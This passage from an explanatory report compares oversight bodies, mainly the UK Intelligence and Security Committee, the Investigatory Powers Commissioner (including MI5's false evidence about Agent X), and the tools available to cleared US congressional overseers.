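Rickover chose the programme's early staff and shaped its habits, including requiring written arguments and naming one person responsible for each task. The arrangement may not work without someone like him.

The programme has now run for longer since Rickover retired than it did under him. GAO's review came nine years after he left, and more than a quarter of the 7,600 reactor-years have accumulated since the NASA study. The structure can evidently outlast its founder. But his successors inherited an organisation he had spent three decades building, so their record does not show that a new internal regulator would do as well under an ordinary director.

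### Which conditions produced the record

| Condition | What is documented | Whether it explains the record |
|---|---|---|
| Long tenure | An eight-year term, and more than 33 years for Rickover | Conjecture |
| One narrow technology | Pressurised-water reactors in all new warship designs since the late 1950s, and laboratories that do no other work | Best supported, because failures develop slowly |
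| No competitor | One American programme, whose main contractors had fixed fees and no bonuses in 2003 | Conjecture |
| A customer who bears the accident | Crews who live beside the reactor, and a navy that needs foreign ports to admit its ships | Conjecture, though the incentive is real |
| Frequent internal checks | Hundreds of audits a year, some of which GAO followed up | Partly supported, at the laboratories and training sites |

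The case for long tenure is that a director who will still be in charge in six years will have to deal with the consequences of shortcuts taken today. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called eight years a minimum, but Richardson was director only from 2012 to 2015. No reactor accident followed, though three years is too short to prove much.

The programme's narrow technological focus has the clearest connection to safety. It has been improving the same basic type of reactor for more than 60 years, and it designs its reactors with large margins, so the crew usually has time to respond to a fault. Failures on the space shuttle could lead to disaster much faster, according to NASA's study.

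The shuttle programme also shows that some of these conditions are not enough. It had no American competitor, it flew one type of vehicle for decades, and its astronauts bore the consequences of an accident. NASA still lost two shuttles and the 14 people aboard them.

Exemption from outside licensing does not produce safety by itself, either. The Army built and ran eight reactors between 1957 and 1976, and the Atomic Energy Commission approved them internally, without public scrutiny. One of them, SL-1 in Idaho, exploded in 1961 and killed three operators. Naval Reactors now uses that accident in its training. The two programmes differed in too many ways for a comparison to show why the Navy's was safer, but the Army may soon provide another comparison. Under its Janus programme, announced in October 2025, it plans to run new reactors under its own permits, with technical help from the Energy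 Department.

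## Access subject to a minister's veto: the UK Intelligence and Security Committee

The UK Parliament's nine-member Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies and can demand secret documents unless a minister decides it should not have them. Parliament created the committee in 1994 to oversee MI5 (which works mainly inside Britain), MI6 (which spies abroad) and GCHQ (which intercepts communications). The Justice and Security Act 2013 strengthened the committee's powers and extended its remit to parts of the Cabinet Office, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. Most of the committee's best-documented setbacks had causes other than the minister's veto, although the veto is its most obvious weakness.

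### Who sits on the committee

The Prime Minister nominates members from both Houses of Parliament after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and each House then votes on its own nominees. Ministers cannot serve. The nine members elect their own chair, so the Prime Minister's preferred candidate can lose. In July 2020 Boris Johnson's government favoured Chris Grayling, but Julian Lewis, another Conservative, voted for himself and won with Labour and Scottish National Party support. The government expelled Lewis from the parliamentary party and readmitted him that December, according to the Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee*. He remained chair until 2024.

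The committee ceases to exist whenever Parliament dissolves for an election, and the Act gives the Prime Minister no deadline for nominating a new one. In 2024 the gap lasted from 30 May to 16 December, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). No parliamentary committee had regular access to the agencies' secrets during that time.

### What the committee can demand and a minister can refuse

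Under the 1994 law, the head of an agency could decide that information was too sensitive for the committee. The 2013 Act moved that decision to ministers. When the committee asks an agency for information, the agency's head must now either provide it or tell the committee that the Secretary of State has decided against disclosure.

A minister can refuse to give the Committee information on two grounds. One is that the information is sensitive and national security requires withholding it. Sensitive information under the Act includes details of particular operations, anything that might reveal sources or methods, and material from a foreign government that has not agreed to its disclosure. The other ground is that the minister would think it proper to withhold the information from an ordinary House of Commons committee, for reasons that need not involve national security. This test is odd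 because the Committee exists to see secrets that ordinary committees cannot. The second ground could cover legal advice or officials' policy advice to ministers, which governments often keep from Parliament.

If the drone with the faulty charge had belonged to a British agency, the committee could have asked for the reports on all nine tests. If refused, it would at least have known that a minister had considered the request. But the Act does not require the minister to report the refusal to Parliament, whereas American agency heads who block an inspector general's inquiry have to explain why to Congress.

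Probably the best-known refusal of documents concerned the RAF drone strike that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria in August 2015. The government did not let the committee see the papers that ministers had read before authorising the strike. In its 2017 report, the committee said that without them it could not assure Parliament that it had been given the full facts.

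The Act also lets the committee examine a particular operation only if the committee and the Prime Minister agree that it is over and is of significant national interest, if the Prime Minister requests it, or if the committee relies on what the agencies volunteer. The committee therefore usually has to wait until an operation has finished, whereas in the United States the President must normally report a covert action to at least eight members of Congress before it starts.

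Unlike American law, the Act contains no general duty to inform the committee, although the organisations it oversees send it quarterly reports. In 2024 the government relaxed the rules on the agencies' use of datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, such as archives of news articles. The agencies were to report to ministers on these datasets every year. The committee asked for the same report to be sent to it and to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance. The government refused and instead required a separate report for the committee alone, containing less information. The committee could not understand why, since a second report gave the agencies more work.

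### Control over what the public reads

The Prime Minister has the final say on what the committee publishes, but may remove material only if it would harm the agencies' work. The agencies first check a draft for factual errors and then ask for redactions. The committee can reject a request, and an agency head who still expects serious damage must argue the point in person. Asterisks in the published report show readers where each redaction was made.

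By convention, the committee asks the Prime Minister to reply to its reports within ten days. When the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) sent its report on Iran to Downing Street on 27 March, it requested an answer by 6 April. The committee had finished writing the report in November 2023, but the checks and redaction requests, interrupted by the election, had taken another 16 months. The report came out in July 2025.

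Some of the committee's reports are never published. In *Intelligence and Security Committee*, a written statement to Parliament in March 2026, Starmer (2026) acknowledged a closed report on cloud technologies, from an inquiry the committee had begun in May 2021. His government's response was also closed. A closed report can still influence the agencies, but the public can't tell whether it has.

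### Two inquiries into rendition

Rendition is the transfer of a prisoner from one country to another outside the normal legal process. After the September 2001 attacks, the CIA used it to move terrorism suspects, some of them to places where they faced torture. The committee has twice investigated Britain's part in this.

In July 2007 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of British complicity in "extraordinary" renditions, meaning those with a real risk of torture or cruel treatment. Binyam Mohamed, a British resident held at Guantánamo Bay, then went to the High Court to obtain documents that might support his claim that he had been tortured. His case uncovered 42 documents the committee had never seen. The court heard that earlier searches had missed them.

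If that explanation is right, nobody decided to hide the documents from the committee. But the committee had relied on the agencies to search their own files and had no good way to tell whether they had searched properly, and the missing documents came to light only through a prisoner's lawsuit.

The government asked the committee to look again in December 2013, after a separate inquiry under a retired judge had stopped early because of police investigations. This time the committee had its new powers, and it reviewed about 40,000 original documents, took some 50 hours of oral evidence and reported in June 2018. It found 232 cases in which British personnel continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. In three cases, MI5 or MI6 had paid, or offered to pay, towards another country's rendition operation.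 In 28 more, the agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to a rendition operation.

The two inquiries did not cover exactly the same question, but the difference between their findings is strong evidence for giving overseers a right to original documents. That right did not extend to questioning witnesses. In the second inquiry, the committee wanted to question officers who had been in the field at the time, and Theresa May's government refused. The committee decided it could not produce a credible account without them and closed the inquiry.

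Ministers do not seem to have needed the veto to refuse, because the committee has no power to summon witnesses. The refusal was therefore not evasion, but it prevented the committee from asking, for example, what an officer had understood when he sent a list of questions to a foreign jailer.

There is a reasonable case for protecting junior officers, who may have followed guidance that their managers got wrong and could face legal action over it. But this was a better reason to set conditions on their evidence than to bar them from appearing, since the committee already hears witnesses in private. In July 2019 the government also decided against a new judge-led inquiry, so nobody with the power to compel these officers has questioned them about the wider pattern.

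### The delayed Russia report

The committee's report on the threat from Russia shows how a government can delay publication even after redactions are complete. The committee began the inquiry in 2017 and had a report ready in March 2019. Checks and redactions took about seven months, and the committee sent the redacted report to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, on 17 October. He had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved for an election in early November. He cleared it on 13 December, the day after he won.

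By then there was no committee to publish the report. Johnson's government took until July 2020 to set up a new one, which published it on 21 July. The report criticised the government for not having looked for evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

The Institute for Government concludes that the delay seemed to be about the committee's findings rather than protecting secrets. The government denied withholding the report and said checks before publication often took several weeks. Those checks might explain the two months the report spent with Johnson, but not the seven months after he cleared it, when the main thing missing was a list of nominees to the committee.

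### Staff and money

The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates government, has employed the committee's staff since 1994. This mattered more from 2013, because the staff then worked for a department they helped to oversee. The committee had previously overseen only the three agencies, but that year its remit grew to include two Cabinet Office units: the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence, and the National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy.

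The government and the committee agreed that this was untenable and planned to move the staff to Parliament. That proved impossible, so the government promised safeguards inside the Cabinet Office. According to the committee's annual report, the government completely ignored these promises in recent years and the staff came under "exceptional pressure". The report doesn't describe the pressure, so outsiders cannot judge how serious it was. But chairs from both main parties have made similar complaints. Lewis (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, told the Commons that the committee had been particularly concerned about the department's dominant role in its affairs. His Labour successor, Beamish (2026), in *Lord Mandelson*, accused the previous Conservative government of cutting the committee's budget and interfering with appointments to it.

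The committee's annual report also compares its own resources with the growth of three bodies it oversees.

| | 2013 | Latest figure in the annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's posts | 15.1 | 9 |
| Committee's budget | £1.84 million | £1.425 million |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation staff | Just over 50 | 116 |
| National Security Secretariat staff | Just over 100 | More than 233 |
| Homeland Security Group staff (Home Office) | Just over 500 | 1,229 |

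The committee's two figures in the last column are for the financial year 2024/25. They reflect cuts of about 40 per cent in posts and 23 per cent in funding, before adjusting for inflation. Annual spending across all the bodies the committee oversees has risen by £3 billion since 2014. In 2022/23 the committee had roughly £1 for every £2,700 spent from the Single Intelligence Account, which funds the three agencies but not Defence Intelligence or the Homeland Security Group.

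The Cabinet Office cut the committee's budget again, to £1.363 million, for the year beginning in April 2025, nine months after Labour took office. Shortly before the 2024 election, the deputy prime minister had agreed to the committee's request for 15 extra temporary posts, but officials had not acted before Parliament dissolved. In May 2025 Lord Beamish warned publicly that without more resources the committee would "not be able to keep its doors open", as The Record reported. Officials confirmed the extra posts in writing later that month.

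Staff shortages weakened the committee, and could have done so even if agencies had answered every request in full, because there might have been nobody to read the answers. At the lowest point, its office had fewer staff than at any time in over 20 years. The committee says that these shortages, together with its other difficulties, left it at times unable to perform its statutory functions.

### A remit that stayed in 2013

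The Act names the three agencies the committee oversees and leaves the other organisations to a memorandum of understanding between the committee and the Prime Minister. While Parliament was debating the bill, ministers said in July 2012 that the committee should oversee substantially all of central government's intelligence and security work. In January 2013 they said the memorandum would be easy to update when departments reorganised. By the end of 2025 they had not updated it, although they had added the National Cyber Force to the committee's remit by letter in 2020.

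Meanwhile, under a policy adopted in 2018, the government had given security tasks to departments that had not traditionally done much of this work, such as business and education. The business department, for example, housed the Investment Security Unit, which advises on whether foreign takeovers of British companies threaten national security. The government then moved the unit into the National Security Secretariat, which the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees, but left scrutiny of the unit to the Commons business committee, which cannot routinely handle classified documents.

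The same work can move beyond the committee's reach when it changes departments. This is not evasion either, because the committee has no legal right to oversee a unit that the memorandum leaves out, but the effect is similar to relabelling an activity.

Parliament tried to force an update to the memorandum in 2023. The government resisted, then accepted a weaker duty to consider whether the memorandum needed changing because of that year's National Security Act. The government invited the committee's views on 28 May 2024, after Parliament had stopped sitting and two days before the committee ceased to exist.

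The committee also lost its most direct way to complain about these problems. It had met the Prime Minister every year for two decades, but the meetings stopped after December 2014. Theresa May, Boris Johnson, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak all left office without holding one.

### Repairs since 2025

Keir Starmer met the Intelligence and Security Committee in July 2025. The committee's *Press Notice Following the Committee’s Meeting with the Prime Minister* called the meeting a "very positive reset". Starmer agreed to provide the extra resources, said the committee's independence must be beyond question, and promised to work with it on its remit.

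By the following spring he had kept part of the promise. In *Intelligence and Security Committee*, a written answer to Parliament dated 20 April, Jarvis (2026) said the Cabinet Office had agreed to the committee's request for more money and staff. It was also reviewing the memorandum and working with the committee on the "best operating model". The committee had already chosen a model in March 2024, when it voted unanimously for an independent office linked to Parliament. It thinks this will probably require a change to the 2013 Act.

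The Commons also gave the committee an unusual new task. On 4 February 2026, MPs demanded government papers about Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to the United States, after revelations about his links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The government accepted a compromise under which it would publish most of the papers itself but send the committee any whose release it thought could harm national security or international relations.

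The committee had to work out the process as it went along. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2026) of 10 February, it called an extraordinary meeting to explain what it needed, but the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, pulled out at the last minute and a colleague came instead. On 5 March the committee considered its first document and directed the government to make the single redaction proposed. It announced this in its *Press Notice* (2026) of 11 March, the day the first papers came out.

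The government proposed redactions to these papers and the committee decided on them, whereas the Prime Minister has the last word on the committee's own reports. The committee still depended on officials to identify which documents it should see. The police also asked the government to withhold some papers during an investigation. On 5 November, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary wrote to Beamish that the police had cleared a number of these, and that her officials would check whether any needed to go to the committee (Little, 2026). The government published another batch on 26 November (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers*, 2026).

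### Tyrie's proposals and the government's case

Andrew Tyrie, a former Conservative MP who founded a parliamentary group on rendition, has used the Mandelson papers to argue for wider reform. He reasons that if the committee is reliable enough to decide what the public may read about an ambassador, Parliament should equip it for the much bigger job it was created to do. University College London's Constitution Unit published his report, *Watching the Watchers*, in June 2026. He said in *Give Parliament's security watchdog teeth* (2026), from the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Extraordinary Rendition, that the committee had the form of parliamentary oversight but not the substance.

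Tyrie wants Parliament to amend the 2013 Act to strengthen the committee's investigative powers, clarify its remit, and stop governments from delaying its appointment or its reports. He also wants whistleblowers to have a clear way to reach the committee, which they now lack. Changing the memorandum is his second choice because it could achieve less. Tyrie has campaigned on rendition for years and is hardly neutral, but most of his criticisms match what the committee has written.

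In February an MP asked whether ministers would give the committee power to summon witnesses and to punish agency members who misled it. Jarvis replied for the government on 1 April that the Act was designed to give the committee the access it needs while protecting national security, and that the arrangements "remain fit for purpose". He did not directly address either power. In opposition two years earlier, he had criticised the lack of meetings between the committee and the Prime Minister.

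The case for keeping some kind of veto is stronger than his short answer suggests. Britain depends heavily on intelligence from other countries, especially the United States, and a foreign agency might share less if British politicians could see its secrets without its consent. The committee also rarely needs an informant's name to judge whether an operation was lawful or well run. These arguments support the first ground for refusal much better than the second, which lets a minister withhold information that has nothing to do with national security. They also don't justify having the Cabinet Office employ the committee's staff or taking seven months to appoint a new committee.

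Agency heads have their own reasons to want a credible committee. According to the annual report, they often describe its oversight as part of their "licence to operate". Oversight does little to provide that licence if the committee cannot afford to read the agencies' documents.

The April answer appears to be the government's latest public statement on the review of the memorandum. The annual meetings, the staff's independence and the remit still depend mainly on the Prime Minister's goodwill. Starmer has since left office, and the 2013 memorandum remains in force until his successor and the committee agree on a new one.

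## Approval and inspection by judges: the UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Except in an emergency, British intelligence agencies may not intercept a suspect's calls or hack his phone until a judge has approved the warrant. Parliament introduced this rule in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which also created the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The Commissioner and his fellow judges approve the warrants and, with a staff of inspectors, later check how agencies used them. US congressional committees and Britain's parliamentary committee can object to an operation, but they cannot stop one by withholding consent.

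### The judges and their staff

The Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, leads a group of part-time Judicial Commissioners, all of whom must hold or have held senior judicial office. The Prime Minister appoints them, and in 2025 reappointed three for another three years, according to the Commissioner's office (IPCO, 2025). Removing one early normally requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament, so they are much harder to dismiss than most American inspectors general.

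The office oversees about 600 public bodies, including police forces, prisons, local councils and the intelligence agencies. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes a panel of technology experts that advises the judges and joins some inspections, including those at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The Home Secretary, whose warrants the judges review, sets the office's budget and allocated £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4 per cent less than the year before. This is roughly 11 times what the parliamentary committee received, but the office warned that further cuts might mean fewer or less thorough inspections.

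### The double lock

Suppose MI5 suspects a man of planning a bombing and wants to listen to his calls. An officer writes an application explaining who he is, what MI5 knows about him and why it needs the calls. The Home Secretary reads it and decides whether to issue a warrant. The application then goes to a Judicial Commissioner, and the warrant takes effect only if she approves it. This is called the double lock.

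The judge reviews the Home Secretary's conclusions that the warrant is necessary on a ground listed in the Act, such as national security, and that the intrusion is proportionate to what MI5 hopes to achieve. She must apply the principles of judicial review, which courts use to check whether government decisions are lawful, and take enough care to meet the Act's privacy duties. If she refuses, she must give written reasons, and the Home Secretary can then ask the Commissioner to decide.

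While Parliament was debating the bill, critics argued that this test would limit judges to checking procedure, and wanted them to decide each case afresh. The criticism is only partly right, because a judge has to look closely at the reasons for an intrusion to assess whether it is proportionate. But even under a stricter test, the judge would still rely on the officer's account of the suspect.

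An urgent warrant can start at once, but a judge must decide within three working days whether it may continue. In 2024, 264 of the 3,058 warrants for intercepting particular targets' communications were urgent, as were 565 of the 3,028 warrants for interfering with their devices.

The double lock deals with the drone inspector's first problem, that she might never hear of the programme. An agency that wants to intercept calls must seek the judge's approval, and intercepting them without lawful authority is a crime. This makes giving late notice or none much riskier. The double lock does much less to prevent false or incomplete statements.

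Many authorisations also fall outside the double lock. Communications data, such as records of who called whom and when, accounted for about 346,000 of the 364,000 authorisations in 2024, and trained staff at IPCO, rather than judges, decide most of these requests. MI5 can also recruit and run an informant without a judge's approval. If it authorises the informant to take part in a crime, it must notify the judges, but they cannot refuse.

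### What officials must provide

Under section 235 of the Act, officials must give the judges whatever documents, information and help they require for their work. Unlike the parliamentary committee's powers, this right to inspect has no clause that allows information to be withheld.

In November 2023, inspectors visiting the Foreign Office noticed that some applications for authority to do otherwise unlawful things abroad referred to documents the inspectors had not seen. They asked for the documents, and officials eventually passed the request to the Foreign Secretary. On 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, he refused, saying the documents were outside the Commissioner's remit. His department offered a summary of his conclusions instead.

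No public body had previously refused the Commissioner a document. Leveson reviewed the matter himself, concluded that the Foreign Secretary was wrong, and sent the next Foreign Secretary a formal request under his power to compel disclosure. He received the documents in September, about ten months after the inspection. His office then stated that "it is for IPCO to determine the relevance of documents", a principle that the American nuclear safety board has struggled to enforce.

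The Act also requires public bodies to report their own errors in using these powers. The three intelligence agencies reported 333 in 2024, up from 222 in 2023. The rise may partly reflect closer checking rather than more rule-breaking. MI5's reported errors with bulk personal datasets (large collections of data, mostly about people who are not suspects) went from 43 to 113 after it began checking more carefully why staff had searched them. Most were typing mistakes. MI5 also found a covert camera still running after its authorisation had ended, looked for others and reported ten more cases.

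The Commissioner must tell a person about an error that affected them only if it caused them significant prejudice or harm and telling them is in the public interest. No error met this standard in 2024, but four did in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). The threshold is high. In 2024 the Commissioner decided that police officers who went to the wrong address because of an administrative mistake had not caused serious harm to the people there.

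IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 36 at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Inspections can uncover problems that no warrant application would mention, but agencies may take years to fix them. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their memory sticks, laptops and other portable devices, and both had a considerable number they could not find. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reported that GCHQ still could not account for thousands of devices. GCHQ blamed poor records and said it had since dealt with the problem.

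### Thirteen refusals

In 2024 the judges refused 13 of about 7,200 requests, or one in 555.

| Type of request | Considered by a judge | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Interfering with a target's devices | 3,036 | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance, such as a hidden microphone in a home | 515 | 0 |
| Bulk powers and bulk datasets | 239 | 1 |
| Keeping material covered by lawyer-client privilege | 144 | 3 |
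| Examining bulk material about a target, or identifying a journalist's source | 222 | 0 |

IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* attributed that year's similarly low number of refusals to careful applications and rigorous judges. This is plausible, because if MI5's lawyers know that a judge will reject a weak case, they have reason to drop it or improve it first. The judges also asked for clarification in 93 cases in 2024, about seven times the number they refused. Most of these 93 cases were approved after the applicant supplied more information or revised the request.

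But a low refusal rate could also mean that judges deferred too readily to ministers, or that agencies misled rigorous judges. If 100 of the 7,200 applications had contained a falsehood that no judge could have spotted, there would still have been 13 refusals. The number of applications that agencies' own lawyers turned down would be better evidence of the judges' influence. Checking a random sample of approved warrant applications against the agencies' files would give better evidence of the agencies' honesty.

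The judges refused three requests to keep privileged material, about 2 per cent of the total and more than ten times the refusal rate for everything else. Three is too few to prove much. But in these cases the agency already has the material, so the judge can consider what it contains, whereas a decision on a new warrant has to rely on a prediction of what the agency will find.

### MI5's data stores

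Agencies must restrict who sees intercepted material and delete what they no longer need. The Home Secretary may approve a warrant only if she is satisfied that the agencies are meeting these safeguards, as Privacy International's *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* explains.

For years MI5 kept intercepted data in computer systems that did not meet the rules, and it told the Commissioner only in 2019. Computer Weekly's *Secret court asked to quash a decade of MI5 surveillance warrants* reports that one of MI5's own documents described conditions in one system as "akin to the Wild West". According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2023), MI5 later conceded that from 2016 to 2019 it had broken the rules on retaining, reviewing and deleting data, and that it should have reported this to IPCO. By not doing so, it evaded oversight, whatever its reason.

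The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2023), a court that hears complaints about the use of these powers, ruled on the matter on 30 January 2023 in a case brought by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. The tribunal found serious failings from late 2014 to April 2019 and blamed "widespread corporate failure" at MI5 and the Home Office (Euronews, 2023). It criticised the Home Office for approving bulk warrants from 2016 without adequate enquiries. MI5 had also broken its duty of candour, the obligation to be open with a court, by not disclosing the problem in an earlier case.

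Judges began approving most of these warrants only in 2018, so the double lock was not in force for most of that period. Even after it took effect, it did not reveal the problem. The minister and the judge both relied on MI5's assurance that its safeguards worked. The judge's approval added a second opinion on whether a warrant was justified, but no independent information about MI5's computers.

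Approving warrants one at a time is also a poor way to detect this kind of failure. An application to intercept a bomber's calls might be entirely accurate about the bomber and still be misleading about where the recordings would go. The fault was in systems that held data from many warrants, so inspectors who examined those systems were more likely to find it than a judge who read the applications.

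The claimants asked the tribunal to quash the warrants, order the destruction of data and award damages. According to Blackstone Chambers, whose barristers represented the claimants, the tribunal refused all three and only declared what had been unlawful. There is a practical case for the refusal, since quashing years of warrants might have disrupted investigations into dangerous people. But it also let MI5 keep the warrants it had obtained on wrong assurances.

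### The false evidence about Agent X

In the second case, MI5 gave a false account to both the courts and the Commissioner. The case concerned a neo-Nazi informant known as Agent X, whose former partner, known as Beth, accused him of abusing her. MI5 normally refuses to confirm or deny that anybody is an informant. But an MI5 officer told Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist who was investigating Agent X, that the man was an informant.

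MI5 then told the High Court that it had never departed from its policy. It relied on the same false evidence in Beth's claim at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and in her challenge to one of the tribunal's rulings. The falsehood led the tribunal to decide wrongly that MI5's defence could be heard in secret, according to *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence*, by Beth's lawyers at the Centre for Women's Justice. This kept the defence from Beth, who had the strongest motive to challenge it.

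The High Court found out that MI5 had given false evidence only because De Simone produced notes and recordings of his conversations. MI5 apologised in January 2025. The BBC's *MI5 false evidence was a serious failing, Cooper says* reported that two reviews then cleared MI5 of deliberate wrongdoing. The government at first resisted giving the court the secret version of one of the reviews.

*Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (Starmer, 2025) reports that the High Court concluded on 2 July 2025 that MI5 had misled the court, the tribunal, the Commissioner and the special advocates. Special advocates are cleared lawyers who represent the excluded side in secret hearings, so their clearance had not protected them from being misled. The court found the earlier investigations inadequate and recommended a new one under the Commissioner. Starmer, then Prime Minister, ordered it that September,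 and Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, led it. MI5 had also misled the Commissioner's office, where Goldring worked, which gave him a good reason to be thorough but also an interest in the outcome.

IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises Goldring's findings. The officer who had spoken to De Simone knew all along what he had done and did not report it. Other people in MI5 also knew. Agent X's file contained evidence that should have led MI5 to check its story. MI5 wrongly assured IPCO more than once that it had followed its policy, relying on the mistaken answers it had already given in court. Its lawyers assumed that everyone who contributed to witness statements understood the duty of candour, and did not explain it to them.

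The double lock did not apply here, because MI5 does not need a judge's approval to run an informant. Inspection was more effective: in 2022 IPCO's inspectors reviewed how MI5 had managed Agent X, found significant failings and required immediate changes. The inspectors could judge MI5's handling of the agent for themselves, but IPCO accepted MI5's account of what the officer had told the BBC, and a journalist's recordings later disproved it.

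MI5 settled Beth's claim in 2026 with an apology and compensation, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). After Goldring's report came out on 16 July, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised urgent action to strengthen oversight of MI5. The agency's director general had already begun reforms, which IPCO is monitoring.

### Why an applicant would tell a judge the truth

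An agency that needs a warrant has a strong reason to explain why its target is dangerous, but less reason to mention facts that might lead the judge to refuse, such as disorder in how it stores data. In an ordinary trial the other side would look for those facts, but nobody represents the suspect when a judge considers a warrant. The judge has to rely on the agency's candour, her own questions and what inspectors have found.

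Agencies apply to the same judges thousands of times a year, which ought to encourage honesty, because an agency that lost the judges' trust would find every later application harder. But an individual officer may still prefer to hide a mistake that could end his career. In the case of Agent X, the officer who could have corrected MI5's account said nothing, even though MI5 would have been far better off correcting it at once.

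The power to approve warrants is most useful when the judges already know what to ask. An agreement with the United States lets British agencies request data directly from American companies. IPCO noticed that a request about one email address could return several years of stored messages, whereas an ordinary interception warrant covers up to six months of future messages. MI5 argued that the judges had to consider only whether targeting the person was justified. Leveson disagreed, and used his power under section 235 to require every agency to state the period covered by its request for stored data. By the end of 2024 MI5 was changing its procedures to comply.

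## What cleared overseers can do with what they learn

A British judge can refuse a warrant, but members of Congress who object to a secret programme cannot veto it. They have to persuade the administration, win over enough colleagues or make the matter public, all of which are harder because of secrecy.

### The options after a secret briefing

| Option | Whose agreement it needs | Known use |
|---|---|---|
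| Object in private | Nobody's | Unknown, because most objections stay secret |
| Write a letter for the record | Nobody's | Several letters have become public, usually years later |
| Cut off funds | Both chambers, plus the president or a two-thirds vote | Angola in 1976 and the Contras in 1984; outsiders cannot count cuts in the secret budget |
| Change the law | Both chambers, plus the president or a two-thirds vote | Major surveillance laws in 1978, 2008 and 2015 |
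| Hold up an appointment | A Senate majority to reject it, though one senator can cause delay | At least three times since 2006 |
| Use the chamber's disclosure procedure | A majority of the intelligence committee, and the whole chamber if the president objects | Twice in the House, both in 2018; apparently never by the full Senate as of 2014 |
| Reveal the secret in debate | Nobody's | One famous case, in 1971 |

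Private objections sometimes work. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall pressed officials for evidence that the NSA's bulk collection of email records was useful, and the NSA ended the programme that year. The senators said officials had been unable to produce the evidence, while officials said the programme ended for operational and cost reasons. In February 2003 Representative Jane Harman wrote to the CIA advising it not to destroy its interrogation videotapes, but it destroyed them in 2005.

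Cutting funds and changing the law are much stronger measures, but a member needs votes from colleagues who may not be allowed to know what they are voting on. The press had already exposed the activity in every case in the table.

The Senate can use appointments to bargain for information. Michael Hayden's nomination in 2006 led to a briefing for the full committees on warrantless surveillance, and senators used John Brennan's nomination in 2013 to obtain secret legal opinions on killing Americans in drone strikes.

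In June 2026 Democrats said they would not vote to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act if President Trump made Bill Pulte acting Director of National Intelligence. Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Trump nominated Jay Clayton for the permanent post, then ordered him not to attend his confirmation hearing, as Roll Call's *An empty committee room defines Senate-White House relations* (2026) recounts. Section 702 had lapsed the previous Friday. One Republican senator said information collected under it supplied 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing. A law with an expiry date gives objectors unusual power, because they only have to stop the renewal bill from passing.

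A single member can also reveal a secret in debate. The Constitution bars prosecutors and courts from punishing members for what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that this was protected. But Gravel got the papers from a leak rather than a briefing, and no member of an intelligence committee is known to have revealed a secret programme this way. The Senate can still punish its own members. Its rules direct the ethics committee to investigate unauthorised disclosures from the intelligence committee, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the penalties can include expulsion.

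### Publishing a secret over the president's objection

The 1976 resolution that created the Senate intelligence committee also gave it a lawful way to publish classified information. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), from a blog on congressional law, sets out the steps:

1. The committee votes that publication would serve the public interest.
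2. It consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders, then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object, personally and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If he does not, the committee may publish.
4. If he objects, the committee or the two leaders together may refer the question to the Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes in public within nine days.

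The House has a similar rule. Its intelligence committee first used it in January 2018, when the Republican majority voted to publish its own memo criticising the FBI and to withhold the Democrats' reply (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). The committee voted to publish the reply a week later. Trump allowed the Republican memo to be published unchanged but delayed the Democratic one until the Democrats had redacted it. Neither intelligence committee appears to have taken a dispute to a vote of its whole chamber.

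Committee leaders have sometimes blocked disclosure themselves. In 2003 Senator Bob Graham asked the Senate Intelligence Committee to seek publication of a secret chapter of the congressional report on the September 2001 attacks. The committee's leaders, Pat Roberts and Jay Rockefeller, refused without holding a vote, and the chapter stayed secret until 2016.

Kate Martin, a civil liberties advocate, told the Anchorage Daily News (2013) that the procedure was still useful in negotiations because the committee could threaten to use it. That is plausible only if members know about the procedure. Wyden, then the committee's most prominent critic of surveillance, told the same newspaper that he had not known it existed.

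### Rockefeller's letter

Rockefeller became the Senate committee's senior Democrat in January 2003 and began receiving the restricted briefings on warrantless surveillance. On 17 July, after his second briefing, he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. Officials had reportedly told him he had to write it himself. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult either, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". Cheney never replied, according to *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller’s Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014), a memo by people who had worked with Rockefeller.

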